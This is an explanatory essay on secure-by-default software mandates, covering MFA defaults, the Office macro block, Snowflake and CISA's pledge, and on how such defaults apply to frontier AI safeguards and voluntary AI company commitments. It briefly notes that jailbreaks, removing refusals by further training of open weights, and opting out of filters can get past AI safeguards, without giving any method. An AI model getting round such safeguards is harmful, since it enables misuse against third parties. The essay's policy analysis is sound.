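# Secure-by-default mandates in software and their applicability to frontier AI model releases

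## What a secure default is and where it can sit in an AI release

A product is secure by default if its protections are on when the customer receives it, at no extra charge and without any action by the customer. Since 2018 governments have pressed software makers to sell products this way, and since 2023 several have extended the idea to artificial intelligence.

Two home routers show the difference. The first ships with the same administrator password as every other unit of its model, printed in a manual that anyone can download. The owner can change it but has to know to do so. The second won't work until the owner creates a password during setup, so its owner is better protected even if they know no more about security than the first owner. The *Secure by Design Pledge* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) suggests other ways to provide this protection,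 such as a random starting password for each unit or a setup password that stops working once installation finishes.

*Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, published in April 2023 by CISA and nine partner agencies in seven countries, is the fullest early official account of the term. Price is part of the agencies' definition, so a protection that customers have to buy separately is not a default. They compare security features to seat belts, which come with every new car, and want makers to include single sign-on and good audit logs in the basic product.

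Secure by design is the wider term and covers development choices that keep whole kinds of flaw out of a product, such as writing it in a programming language that prevents common memory errors. A router that requires a new password has a secure default, but its design is still insecure if its code is full of such errors.

A default also differs from a lock. Customers can change an adjustable setting freely, can change an approval-only setting only with the provider's permission, and cannot change a locked setting at all. Official texts blur these differences. Under a heading that tells makers to "mandate" multi-factor authentication (MFA, signing in with a second proof of identity besides the password) for administrators, CISA and its partners ask only for an adjustable setting, with MFA opt-out and regular reminders for anyone who has not enrolled. A page later they describe a lock, writing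 that ideally a setting should not exist because the maker has built the safest choice into the product. Where a choice remains, they want makers to replace the "hardening guide", which explains how to make a product safe, with a "loosening guide", which explains what the customer risks by relaxing the setting, and to leave the decision to the customer's senior executives. Their paper does not discuss approval-only settings, which leave the decision with the provider, though these matter a good deal for AI.

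### Why governments turned to the makers

The main argument for moving the burden of security from customers to makers is that makers are better able to carry it. The agencies observe that IT staff are overloaded and that many organisations have never heard of the hardening guide for the product they run. Makers, meanwhile, have tended to fix flaws after the sale and leave customers to install the patches at their own expense. The US National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023, which CISA quoted in support of the paper, said that end users bear "too great a burden". In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, compared software to cars. For decades, she argued, people blamed drivers for deaths that safer design would have prevented, and they now blame software users for failing to install updates. The analogy is good, but it is advocacy. The 2023 paper gives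 no figures on how much any default reduces harm, and the agencies concede that the changes may raise development costs and disrupt how customers use their software.

Governments have four levers for getting makers to act:

- A **pledge** is a public promise. CISA's is voluntary, and the agency neither enforces it nor checks that signers keep it.
- A **purchasing condition** makes a government contract depend on stated security practices.
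- **Product law** sets conditions for selling at all, as the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does.
- **Liability** makes a vendor pay for harm after the event.

Only the last three are mandates, meaning requirements backed by law, a purchasing condition or legal liability. There are three separate questions about a default: whether it protects anyone, whether a mandate caused the vendor to adopt it, and whether it stays in place when a customer wants it removed.

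### From developer to user

A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available, usually passes through several organisations before reaching users. Suppose a developer trains a model, and a cloud company runs it on its servers and sells access over a network, which makes it a hosted model. A group of clinics, the deployer, then builds it into a chatbot that answers patients' questions and books appointments. The developer and the cloud company are both providers, since each develops the model or offers access to it. Several safeguards, meaning measures that limit harmful use or behaviour of the model, can be placed along this chain.

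Trained refusals are the deepest kind of default. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and this tendency is stored in the model's parameters, or "weights", the numbers that training produces. No setting turns it off, but a deployer can try to counteract it with written instructions, or with further training if the provider sells that service. A user can also try a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards.

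Safety classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests or answers and block or redirect those they classify as harmful. They run on the server, so its operator can turn them off for one customer and leave them on for the rest, which makes them the AI safeguard most like an ordinary software setting.

Tool permissions matter once the model is an AI agent that can run code, browse or send messages, and the deployer makes most of the choices about them. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) gives examples in its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025). For a chatbot connected to a booking system, it recommends the narrowest access that will do the job, and suggests giving a security specialist the full list of permissions and asking what harm they would allow. The chatbot may schedule appointments or order office supplies by itself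 so long as a person can cancel them. An operator has to approve each personalised customer package first, because these carry more legal and reputational risk. ETSI also suggests switching off abilities that the product does not use, such as speech in a text-only support bot. Some of its advice is for the provider instead. For example, a company offering a model as a platform should supply a fixed set of voices and not let customers clone one.

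Access tiers, the simplest form of approval-only setting, determine which version of a model each user gets. The ordinary tier has all the safeguards, while a trusted-access programme gives vetted users a model with some of them lifted.

It is hard to say which default is the secure one for data retention, the period for which a provider keeps what customers type. Keeping less data protects customers if someone breaks in, but the provider may need that data to investigate an attack or trace a pattern of misuse. Under the official guidance, providers should log inputs for such investigations, but treat the logs as sensitive data and respect privacy law.

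| Safeguard | Protective default | Who can change it on a hosted model | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Model declines harmful requests | Provider, by retraining; deployer, if the provider sells further training | The recipient can train them away |
| Safety classifiers | On for every request | Provider, which may give the deployer a switch | Absent unless the recipient adds them |
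| Tool permissions | Off until someone grants them | Deployer, within what the provider offers; sometimes the user | The recipient decides |
| Access tiers | Full safeguards for all but vetted users | Provider | No tiers remain |
| Data retention | Depends on the threat | Provider, sometimes by contract with the deployer | The recipient keeps the data, or does not |

The last column describes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) explains that a person who runs a model on their own hardware does not use the support systems that surround the same model in an app or a browser. Only the model's refusals come with the downloaded file, and the recipient has full control of that file. A developer can still recommend a filter or publish one alongside the weights, but cannot make anyone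 run it. A rule about a model's "default" therefore has to specify whether it covers the weights or the service built around them.

### How officials extended the idea to AI

CISA took the first step in August 2023. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, by CISA staff members Lai and Spring, argued that AI is a type of software, so AI systems must also be secure out of the box, with little or no configuration and at no extra charge. In October, CISA and its partners updated the April paper to say that its principles also apply to makers of AI systems and models, as Axios reported in *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023).

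On 26 November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published guidance specifically for AI, the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors, and 23 cybersecurity organisations endorsed it (CISA, 2023). The agencies wrote that many applications still have one provider and one user, but that this is becoming less common, and that users further down the supply chain usually cannot see enough of a component to judge its risks. They therefore said providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of those users. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

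The NCSC and its partners ask providers to make the most secure setting the default, limit access to what each user needs, and explain riskier capabilities and have users opt in to them. They also repeat the view from the April paper that the safest setting should ideally be the only one. All of this was advice, but two months later Spring (2024) proposed a link to a mandate. The slide presentation suggested adding new practices for generative AI to the form on which US federal suppliers attest to their security practices.

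The UK government published the next text, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on 31 January 2025. It has thirteen principles and uses "shall" for its requirements, although the code as a whole is voluntary. It probably doesn't cover companies that sell models without developing or deploying them, such as a marketplace that only resells someone else's model. The government points these sellers to its general software code instead. A cloud company that sells a model and also deploys it for customers would count as a "system operator" and so be covered.

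The UK government wrote the code to become an international standard. ETSI turned it into a technical specification, issued in April 2025, and then into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. EVS, the Estonian body, had its edition in force by 31 December 2025. Its catalogue entry lists no directive or regulation tied to the standard, so the standard appears to be a voluntary benchmark with no EU law behind it. In January 2026 the method for assessing conformity was still in development, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, and the government planned to update its code to match the standard.

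The guidelines include a secure default, but no provision of the ETSI standard requires settings to start in their most secure position. Three provisions come close. Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and they must analyse the security risks whenever they add or change a setting. Developers must also manage the risk from functions that a product does not need. The UK code has the same three provisions in almost the same words. A company could arguably ship a setting in a less secure position and still conform if it had analysed the risk and managed it another way. ETSI's separate guide recommends switching unused functions off, but a company can meet the standard without following the guide.

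### Attackers and misusers

Nearly all of this guidance concerns attacks on the AI system, such as stealing weights, poisoning training data, or hiding instructions in a document for the model to read. AI safeguards often have a different purpose, which is to stop a customer from using an intact model to hurt someone else. Officials knew that their guidance dealt mainly with attacks on the system. Lai and Spring wrote that AI must be secure by design whatever the outcome of the debate over guardrails for the most powerful systems. The NCSC and its partners placed safety testing outside the scope of their guidelines, though they included one sentence asking providers to apply controls against malicious use.

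Security and misuse safeguards overlap in places. Narrow tool permissions limit the damage an agent can do, whether an outsider has hijacked it or its own user has bad intentions. Protecting a hosted model's weights is ordinary security work, but it also keeps the misuse filters in place, since a thief could run the stolen weights without them.

But an AI model's filter restrains a different kind of person than a router's password setting does, and that affects how much a default can do. The router's owner benefits from a strong password and has little reason to go back to a weak one, so an adjustable setting provides most of the protection. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack benefits from turning the filter off, and will do so if it is adjustable. Only an approval-only or locked setting is of much use against that person. Either kind also restricts customers with honest reasons for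 the same request, such as a security researcher who needs working attack code to test a defence. An approval-only setting can let the researcher through, but the provider then has to decide who counts as one.

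## Protections that vendors switched on for everyone

People tend to leave default settings unchanged, so a vendor can protect millions of accounts by changing one. Five such changes at large software companies since 2019 provide some evidence on whether they reduce harm, but that evidence is less complete than the vendors' announcements suggest.

### Two-step sign-in at Google and Microsoft

Before 2021, owners of Google accounts generally had to turn on two-step verification, Google's name for MFA, themselves. Google then began enrolling people automatically. Kim (2022), Google's director of account security, reported in *Making you safer with 2SV* that by February 2022 Google had enrolled more than 150 million people and had also required the second step for more than 2 million YouTube creators. Kim also reported a 50% drop in compromised accounts "among those users".

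The 50% figure is too loosely defined to rely on. Kim's wording suggests that Google compared the same people before and after, but 9to5Google described the fall as relative to people who were not enrolled. A before-and-after figure could reflect fewer attacks that year, and a comparison between groups could reflect which accounts Google enrolled first. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* pointed out that Google did not disclose how many accounts were compromised. The direction is probably right, because better studies of MFA point the same way.

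Microsoft did something similar for business customers with "security defaults", a set of sign-in rules. Small customers previously had MFA only if someone set it up, and Microsoft had found that many "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked". From October 2019, every new customer organisation started with MFA on, whatever its licence. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reports that by May 2022 the defaults covered more than 30 million organisations, which had 80% less compromise than Microsoft's business customers as a whole. Microsoft then began extending the defaults to older customers that had never changed their security settings, a further 60 million accounts. Administrators could postpone the change for up to 14 days or opt out.

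The 80% figure compares different organisations, so it could overstate or understate the effect of the defaults. Organisations with the defaults were mostly newer, and some may have held little worth stealing. But Weinert observes that organisations without security staff, the ones the defaults are meant for, often suffer the most compromises. The comparison group also includes the protected organisations, so the gap is smaller than it would be against unprotected organisations alone.

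Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, tried to measure the effect of MFA more carefully. All of them worked at Microsoft. They started from business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022, a sample of which specialists had checked by hand. The specialists had found 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without. Since nobody can check every account, the researchers used random samples to estimate what share of all compromises the specialists had caught, and scaled up. That gave a compromise rate of 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without:

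1 − (0.0079 / 1.0071) = 99.22% less risk

Much of that result comes from the scaling. The researchers estimated that the specialists had caught between 2% and 3% of compromises in the MFA group but about 0.2% in the other group. If the share had been the same in both, the reduction would have been about 91%. Organisations that set up MFA are probably also more careful in other ways, and the study does not adjust for that.

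A second test in the same paper is more reliable because it doesn't depend on comparing careful customers with careless ones. The researchers took 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and found 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had demonstrably tried the stolen password. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attacks. Without it, the password would usually have been enough to get in. Codes sent by text message failed more often than Microsoft's authenticator app, but still only 1.66% of the time.

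Meyer and colleagues work for the vendor, and determined attackers succeed more often than average. An earlier Google study of consumer accounts, which they cite, found that sign-in challenges and MFA stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person.

MFA can stop nearly every attack that relies on a stolen password and still prevent a much smaller share of all incidents, because account takeovers are only one kind of incident. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared the controls that cyber insurers ask for with the incidents companies later had. It found that automated hardening, in which software applies secure settings across a company's systems, reduced risk more than MFA did, Computer Weekly reported. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of the research, ranked reducing the number of exposed systems first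 and fast patching second. It also noted that no authority collects such evidence and ranks controls by it.

### Why a default can matter more than a stronger protection

A simple formula shows why vendors bother with defaults at all:

share of harm prevented = share of users covered × effectiveness of the protection

Suppose 10% of customers opt in to a protection that stops 99% of attacks (both numbers are invented). It prevents 0.10 × 0.99, or about 10%, of the harm. Now suppose the vendor switches the same protection on for everyone and lets people opt out. Microsoft turned on security defaults for 20 million customers on its free tier, and 94% keep them. At that rate, the protection prevents 0.94 × 0.99, or about 93%, of the harm. A protection that stops only half of attacks (also an invented number) would still prevent 47% if it were on by default. One that stops only about 11% of attacks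 would prevent as much harm as the strong protection that customers have to opt in to.

The 94% comes from an undated marketing page, and free customers may be the least likely to change a default setting. A large company with old software that cannot handle MFA has more reason to opt out. But the figure is a plain count that needs no comparison group, so it avoids the main objection to the 50% and 80% figures.

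The formula assumes that every user faces the same risk. If, to take an invented figure, the 6% who opt out would have suffered 30% of the harm, the default reaches only 70% of it, and the result drops from 93% to 69%. The skew could be far worse for an AI content filter, since people planning misuse would be the first to opt out.

Coverage also depends on whether a vendor changes existing accounts or only new ones. When Amazon Web Services (AWS) tightened the default settings on its storage "buckets", the containers in which customers keep files, it changed only new buckets and left existing ones as they were. Buckets had always started out private, but owners could open one to the public by accident (AWS, 2022). A setting called Block Public Access, launched in 2018, prevents that. At first it was on by default only for buckets that customers made through the AWS website. Buckets made by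 code did not get it by default until April 2023, under a change announced in AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022). The same change switched off access control lists, an older way of granting access to files. By 27 April both defaults applied to new buckets in every region, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*.

Without a count of affected buckets, or of leaks before and after the change, nobody outside AWS can say how much harm this prevented. The reasoning is still sound, because the setting guards against owners' mistakes, which do not adapt to a new defence as attackers do.

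### Office macros and what attackers did next

Macros are small programs inside Office documents. Criminals used to email documents with malicious macros and persuade recipients to run them with one click on "Enable content" in a warning bar. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Windows now attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to files from the internet. When someone opens a marked file with macros, Office blocks the macros and shows a warning without that button. The user can still run them by opening the file's properties and ticking "Unblock". The block covers Office on Windows only, and Microsoft's documentation lists the affected versions but not the number of users.

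Microsoft announced the change in February 2022, began rolling it out to preview users in April, and started reversing it in early July. The Hacker News (2022) reported that a Microsoft employee cited feedback and apologised that the reversal had begun before any announcement. The company said the reversal was temporary while it made the block easier to use. Some clients had complained, according to The Record, and security experts heavily criticised the reversal. Microsoft restored the block later that month and began the general release on 27 July. Businesses on the slowest update schedule waited until January 2023. The episode showed how easily a company can withdraw a default that it adopted voluntarily.

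The measurements come from two companies that do not make Office, although both sell security services. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. That period ended a month before the block's general release, when most Office users still had the old button. Attackers therefore seem to have been responding to Microsoft's announcements, including one in October 2021 about an older kind of Excel macro, although journalists credited the block. Later data from IBM fit the block better. Spam carrying Office documents with malicious macros fell by 93% in 2023, with almost none after late March. Both companies saw the collapse in separate data, so there is little doubt that it happened.

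Attackers, however, switched to other file types. As macro use declined, Proofpoint counted nearly 175% more campaigns that used container files, such as ISO disk images and RAR archives, or Windows shortcut files. Campaigns that used shortcut files rose by 1,675%, so there must have been very few before. Containers got around the new rule because Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container but not on the document inside it.

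Defenders learned to spot disk images, which people rarely email for legitimate reasons. In early 2023 several large criminal groups tried attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, until Microsoft blocked dangerous files inside those too. IBM then saw a shift to links and PDFs, which companies can't simply ban, and to a flaw in Office's equation editor that Microsoft had patched in 2017. By May 2023 no single method had replaced macros, and criminals were still trying one technique after another, according to Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way*.

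Neither company counted infections or money lost, so the evidence shows that the block closed one route and does not show how much harm it prevented overall. The formula needs another term for this:

share of harm prevented = coverage × effectiveness × (1 − share of blocked attacks that succeed by another route)

If a default covers 90% of users and stops 95% of macro attacks, but half of the blocked attacks succeed by another route, it prevents about 43% of the harm rather than 86%. All three figures are invented, and the last is the only one nobody has measured. That share is probably well above zero but below 100%, because criminals would not have spent a year looking for a replacement for an easy, reliable method if the alternatives had been just as good.

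### Snowflake's move from a default to a requirement

Snowflake stores and analyses data for large companies. In 2024 criminals signed in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords and took data belonging to AT&T, Ticketmaster, Santander and others. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified about 165 customers that might have been exposed, and that some of the passwords had been stolen as far back as November 2020. According to SecurityWeek, the accounts the criminals entered had no multi-factor authentication (MFA), and about 80% had a known earlier exposure of their credentials.

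Snowflake responded by turning MFA on for human users in accounts created from October 2024. The change did not protect existing accounts, including those the thieves had just robbed. Snowflake, which had signed CISA's pledge, also promised to block password-only sign-in by November 2025, which would turn the default into a requirement.

The deadline slipped by almost a year. Under the timetable in Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, the rule took effect for people using the company's own web interface between September 2025 and January 2026, but they could still connect from other tools with only a password. The rule applied to new users from May 2026. The last stage, from August to October 2026, was to cover everyone and stop automated programs from using passwords at all. Snowflake had already moved the end of that stage from August to October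 after customers complained that the earlier milestones were too complex. Trial and "reader" accounts are exempt. According to Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub*, a customer's administrators can also extend their own enforcement dates for a while.

When it announced the plan, Snowflake declined to say how many customers used MFA, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so no before-and-after figure exists. Compulsory MFA would still very likely have stopped most of the 2024 thefts, because the attackers used stolen passwords on accounts with no second login step. Meyer and colleagues found MFA to be 98.6% effective in a similar situation.

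That protection would not have stopped the next campaign. In 2026 the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into Anodot, an analytics company whose software connects to its clients' Snowflake accounts, and stole authentication tokens, which let one program access another without a new sign-in. More than a dozen Snowflake customers lost data, according to TechRadar's *Third-party integration tool Anodot data breach hits Snowflake customers*. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* reports that the tokens bypassed password-based controls. Google had already seen a different group searching stolen data for Snowflake tokens and AWS access keys in August 2025.

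The dozen victims can't be compared directly with the earlier 165, because the 165 were customers who might have been exposed, and ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen from dozens of companies through Anodot. This time the thieves at least had to break into another company first, whereas in 2024 an old password had been enough.

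## The US Secure by Design pledge and AI companies' voluntary commitments

With its Secure by Design pledge, CISA tried to spread secure defaults through the software industry without a law. It listed Snowflake's announcement that it would block password-only sign-in among the pledge's progress reports. AI companies have also made voluntary promises to governments. In both cases, it is hard to tell whether a company kept its promise, and harder to tell whether the promise changed anything.

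### What the signers promised

CISA launched the pledge on 8 May 2024 with 68 companies. It covers business software, including cloud services, but not consumer products or physical devices. Each signer promises a good-faith effort towards seven goals over the following year. If it makes "measurable progress" on a goal, it should publish how it did so within that year. If it doesn't, CISA encourages it to explain what it tried and what got in the way, but a signer that does neither faces no penalty.

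CISA suggests several kinds of evidence for each goal, and some are much stronger than others:

| Goal | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More use of MFA | Enrolment figures over time, by type of user | Taking part in forums on sign-in standards |
| Fewer default passwords | Number of products that still have them | A blog post on how the company is moving away from them |
| Fewer whole classes of flaw | Analysis of what caused the company's flaws over time | A roadmap for one class |
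| More customers installing patches | Share of customers on each version | A blog post on steps taken to encourage patching |
| A policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws | The published policy | Blog posts on lessons learned from it |
| Better public records of flaws | Type of flaw and affected product named in every record | A description of when the company issues a record |
| Evidence of break-ins for customers | A stated policy on which logs customers get and for how long | A roadmap for adding logs |

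A vendor can work towards the MFA goal by switching MFA on for everyone, including single sign-on in the basic product, or adding what CISA calls "seat belt chimes", banners that keep reminding people who haven't enrolled. Helping to develop sign-in standards also counts, if the vendor explains how that will lead to progress. Two signers could therefore both report progress even if one has turned MFA on for every customer and the other has mainly worked on standards.

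The default-password goal is similar. CISA suggests that companies change new products and also run campaigns to move existing customers off shared passwords. But it sets no deadline for eliminating those passwords, and a company need only be "moving past" them to report progress.

Signers can also act on all their products at once, or start with a few and publish a roadmap for the rest. Some of this looseness was a concession. Cybersecurity Dive reported that industry executives pushed back on CISA's original plan, which had firmer commitments. Jack Cable, who helped run the programme, told The Record that the goals had to be ambitious but also something that "companies felt comfortable committing to".

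### Who signed and what they reported

The number of signers grew quickly. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* page listed 183 companies at one point, and Cable put the total at 248 about six months after the launch. A later version of the page listed 267. Bright Defense, a company that sells security reviews, reported in *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) that the page showed 367 by July 2026. But an executive at Trend Micro, which signed the pledge, called the signers "a very small fraction of developers in the world".

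Far fewer companies have shown results. Cable counted "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports in The Record's late-2024 interview, *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, though no signer had yet reached its one-year deadline. An undated version of CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page links to reports from ten companies. One of those reports is the Snowflake announcement, whose deadline later slipped.

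Five large signers described their first six months in The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*. One of them, AWS, began requiring MFA for administrator accounts in July 2024. Its security chief, Chris Betz, said that since April 2024 nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in MFA for the first time. This probably improved security, since MFA stops nearly all attacks that rely on a stolen password. But AWS did not say how many customers still had no MFA, and its count starts before the pledge existed.

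Microsoft began requiring MFA for several of its cloud services in October 2024, and started publishing records of critical flaws in its cloud products even when customers had nothing to patch. Fortinet, which makes network security equipment, turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and said more customers were now getting patches. Okta, which sells sign-in software, had finished three of the pledge's seven goals. Sophos, another security company, said it had met the core requirements of all seven, although it wrote in its July 2025 report that it had not fully realised every goal, according to Bright Defense.

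Much of this would probably have happened without the pledge. Betz said that AWS was already "well aligned" with the pledge on the day it signed. Fortinet had already eliminated default passwords, Sophos had already required MFA for all users, and Microsoft had been labelling its flaws by type since January 2024. Companies with little left to do have the most to gain from signing, since they get the publicity for little work.

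Okta provides the best evidence that the pledge changed something. Its security chief said that in making the commitment, the company found exceptions to some of its defaults and planned to close them. At the time, 91% of its administrative users had MFA, and it set a target of 100% for administrators of its workforce product. Cable said the programme as a whole let companies make small improvements faster than before, which seems plausible. The pledge probably brought some changes forward, but there is little sign that it produced many that companies had not already planned.

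A better test would compare signers with similar companies that did not sign, before and after May 2024. The pledge's goal on public records of flaws would suit this test, because both groups file those records and anyone can count how many are complete. Cable said CISA was working on such measurements for signers, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

No independent audit of the signers appears to exist either. CISA had planned to have a civil-society organisation review their progress, because it did not want to be "both the convener and the arbiter" of the pledge. It also decided against removing companies that failed to report. Cable wanted the public to see which companies had followed through, and expected a blank space on the progress page to embarrass those that had not. But only ten companies are on the page and more than 250 are not, so a blank space causes little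 embarrassment.

### Fewer people to run it

The programme then lost its leaders. Cable left CISA in January 2025. On 21 April the other two senior advisers behind it, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced that they were leaving too, as MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST* reports. Both accepted the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer. CISA's acting director said the agency's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. A month before the advisers' announcement, the software trade group BSA had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", without naming the pledge. One person who knew the programme told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA might renew it but deprive it of resources, "essentially shuttering it".

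CISA as a whole shrank as well, with nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, having quit or lost their jobs by August 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The agency has since tried to rebuild. In September it had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, but it was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*). The acting director's memo of 2 November listed national cyber defence and the security of key infrastructure among the agency's top priorities for the year (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities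 for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*).

In mid-2026 the pledge was still gaining signers and still had its original seven goals. In 2024 officials had discussed adding stricter goals in its second year, including a requirement to eliminate some of the "bad practices" that CISA had listed in a separate publication. The number of signers grew from just over 250 in April 2025 to 367 in July 2026, but CISA had fewer staff to follow up with them during that period, so the total is a poor guide to how well the programme is doing.

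Some of the work has moved outside government. On 9 November 2026, Zabierek and Lord launched a nonprofit, described in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*. They plan to measure the state of software security and change the incentives that lead software makers to put speed to market ahead of safety. They were also asking for donations, so they may not be able to measure much for some time.

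### What AI companies promised the White House

The Biden White House had used the same approach on AI a year before CISA's pledge. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and audio, publish what their models can and can't do, research harms to society, and work on society's biggest problems.

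The companies' eight voluntary commitments do not include a promise to deliver models with safeguards switched on. The labelling commitment comes closest, since a company can build labels into every image its model makes. In July 2023, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did not cover existing products.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) assessed how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. Two of them independently made each of the 480 scoring decisions, and the whole team settled any disagreements. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

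The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two different averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but its other details fit only the lower one. There were three indicators, so 48 points were available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and the two remaining companies must have earned one each:

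(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 48 = 8 / 48 ≈ 17%

Rewards for outsiders who report flaws came next, at 34%, with eight companies scoring zero. Labelling had the highest average, at 92%, partly because some companies make no images or sound and so had nothing to label. The eight that do averaged 84%.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may have done the work without publishing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Companies have the strongest reason to withhold details about weight security, because a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators based on public documents, so the others could presumably have published more.

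The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. The two researchers agreed on 76% of their first scores, and much of the disagreement came from vague wording. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to "advance privacy". Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, so Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

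As with AWS, we can't tell from the scores what the promises caused. The first seven signers averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better. OpenAI might have scored about as well without signing.

### From Seoul to Paris

In May 2024, the same month as CISA's pledge, 16 AI companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This was a more serious promise than any on the White House list, because keeping it could mean giving up a product. It was also easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change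 them.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how easily a company can rewrite a voluntary commitment. Since 2023, the policy had committed Anthropic to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and no regulator had to approve the change. The decision did some harm to Anthropic's reputation. The Next Web reported that the organisers of a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision.

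A promise to pause is much harder to keep than a promise to turn on MFA. Turning on MFA brings a vendor some extra support calls and protects its own customers. A company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that carry on. It loses most when its new model is most valuable, so the pressure to break a voluntary commitment is greatest in the situation the commitment was written for.

The most recent large pledge is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and dropped the Japanese company Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or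 Meta. Both texts call for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch government's version adds "verification".

Developers who signed commit to disclosing their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to building mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. A buyer or regulator could at least ask to see such a mechanism. The commitment on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it need not change anything. On open-weight models, they acknowledge only that people can remove the safeguards and that the problem is important. The signatories suggest incentives for companies to put safety first "from the design phase", but they do not mention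 defaults or set a deadline. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth.

### What makes a pledge worth having

Speed is the best argument for pledges. CISA signed up 68 companies without waiting for Congress, and the White House got commitments from the leading AI developers before any of them faced a general AI law. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary goal, and that the same promise can work in countries with very different legal systems.

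Pledges can also spread good habits. CISA held regular technical meetings, usually with about 150 people present, where signers compared notes. Cable said one practice spreading among them was publishing records of flaws in cloud products, which went beyond what they had promised. Pledges also give buyers something to ask about. Bright Defense suggests asking a signer which products its pledge covers, whether MFA and logs cost extra, and what has changed since it signed. A buyer can ask a company that never signed the same questions. Asking only helps customers large enough to get an answer, though, and they often have security staff already.

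However, a company can sign a pledge, change nothing and still look responsible. Wang and colleagues warn of this "illusion" of action. The companies that most need to improve can decline to sign, and those that sign can withdraw when the promise becomes expensive to keep, much as Microsoft was free to suspend its block on Office macros.

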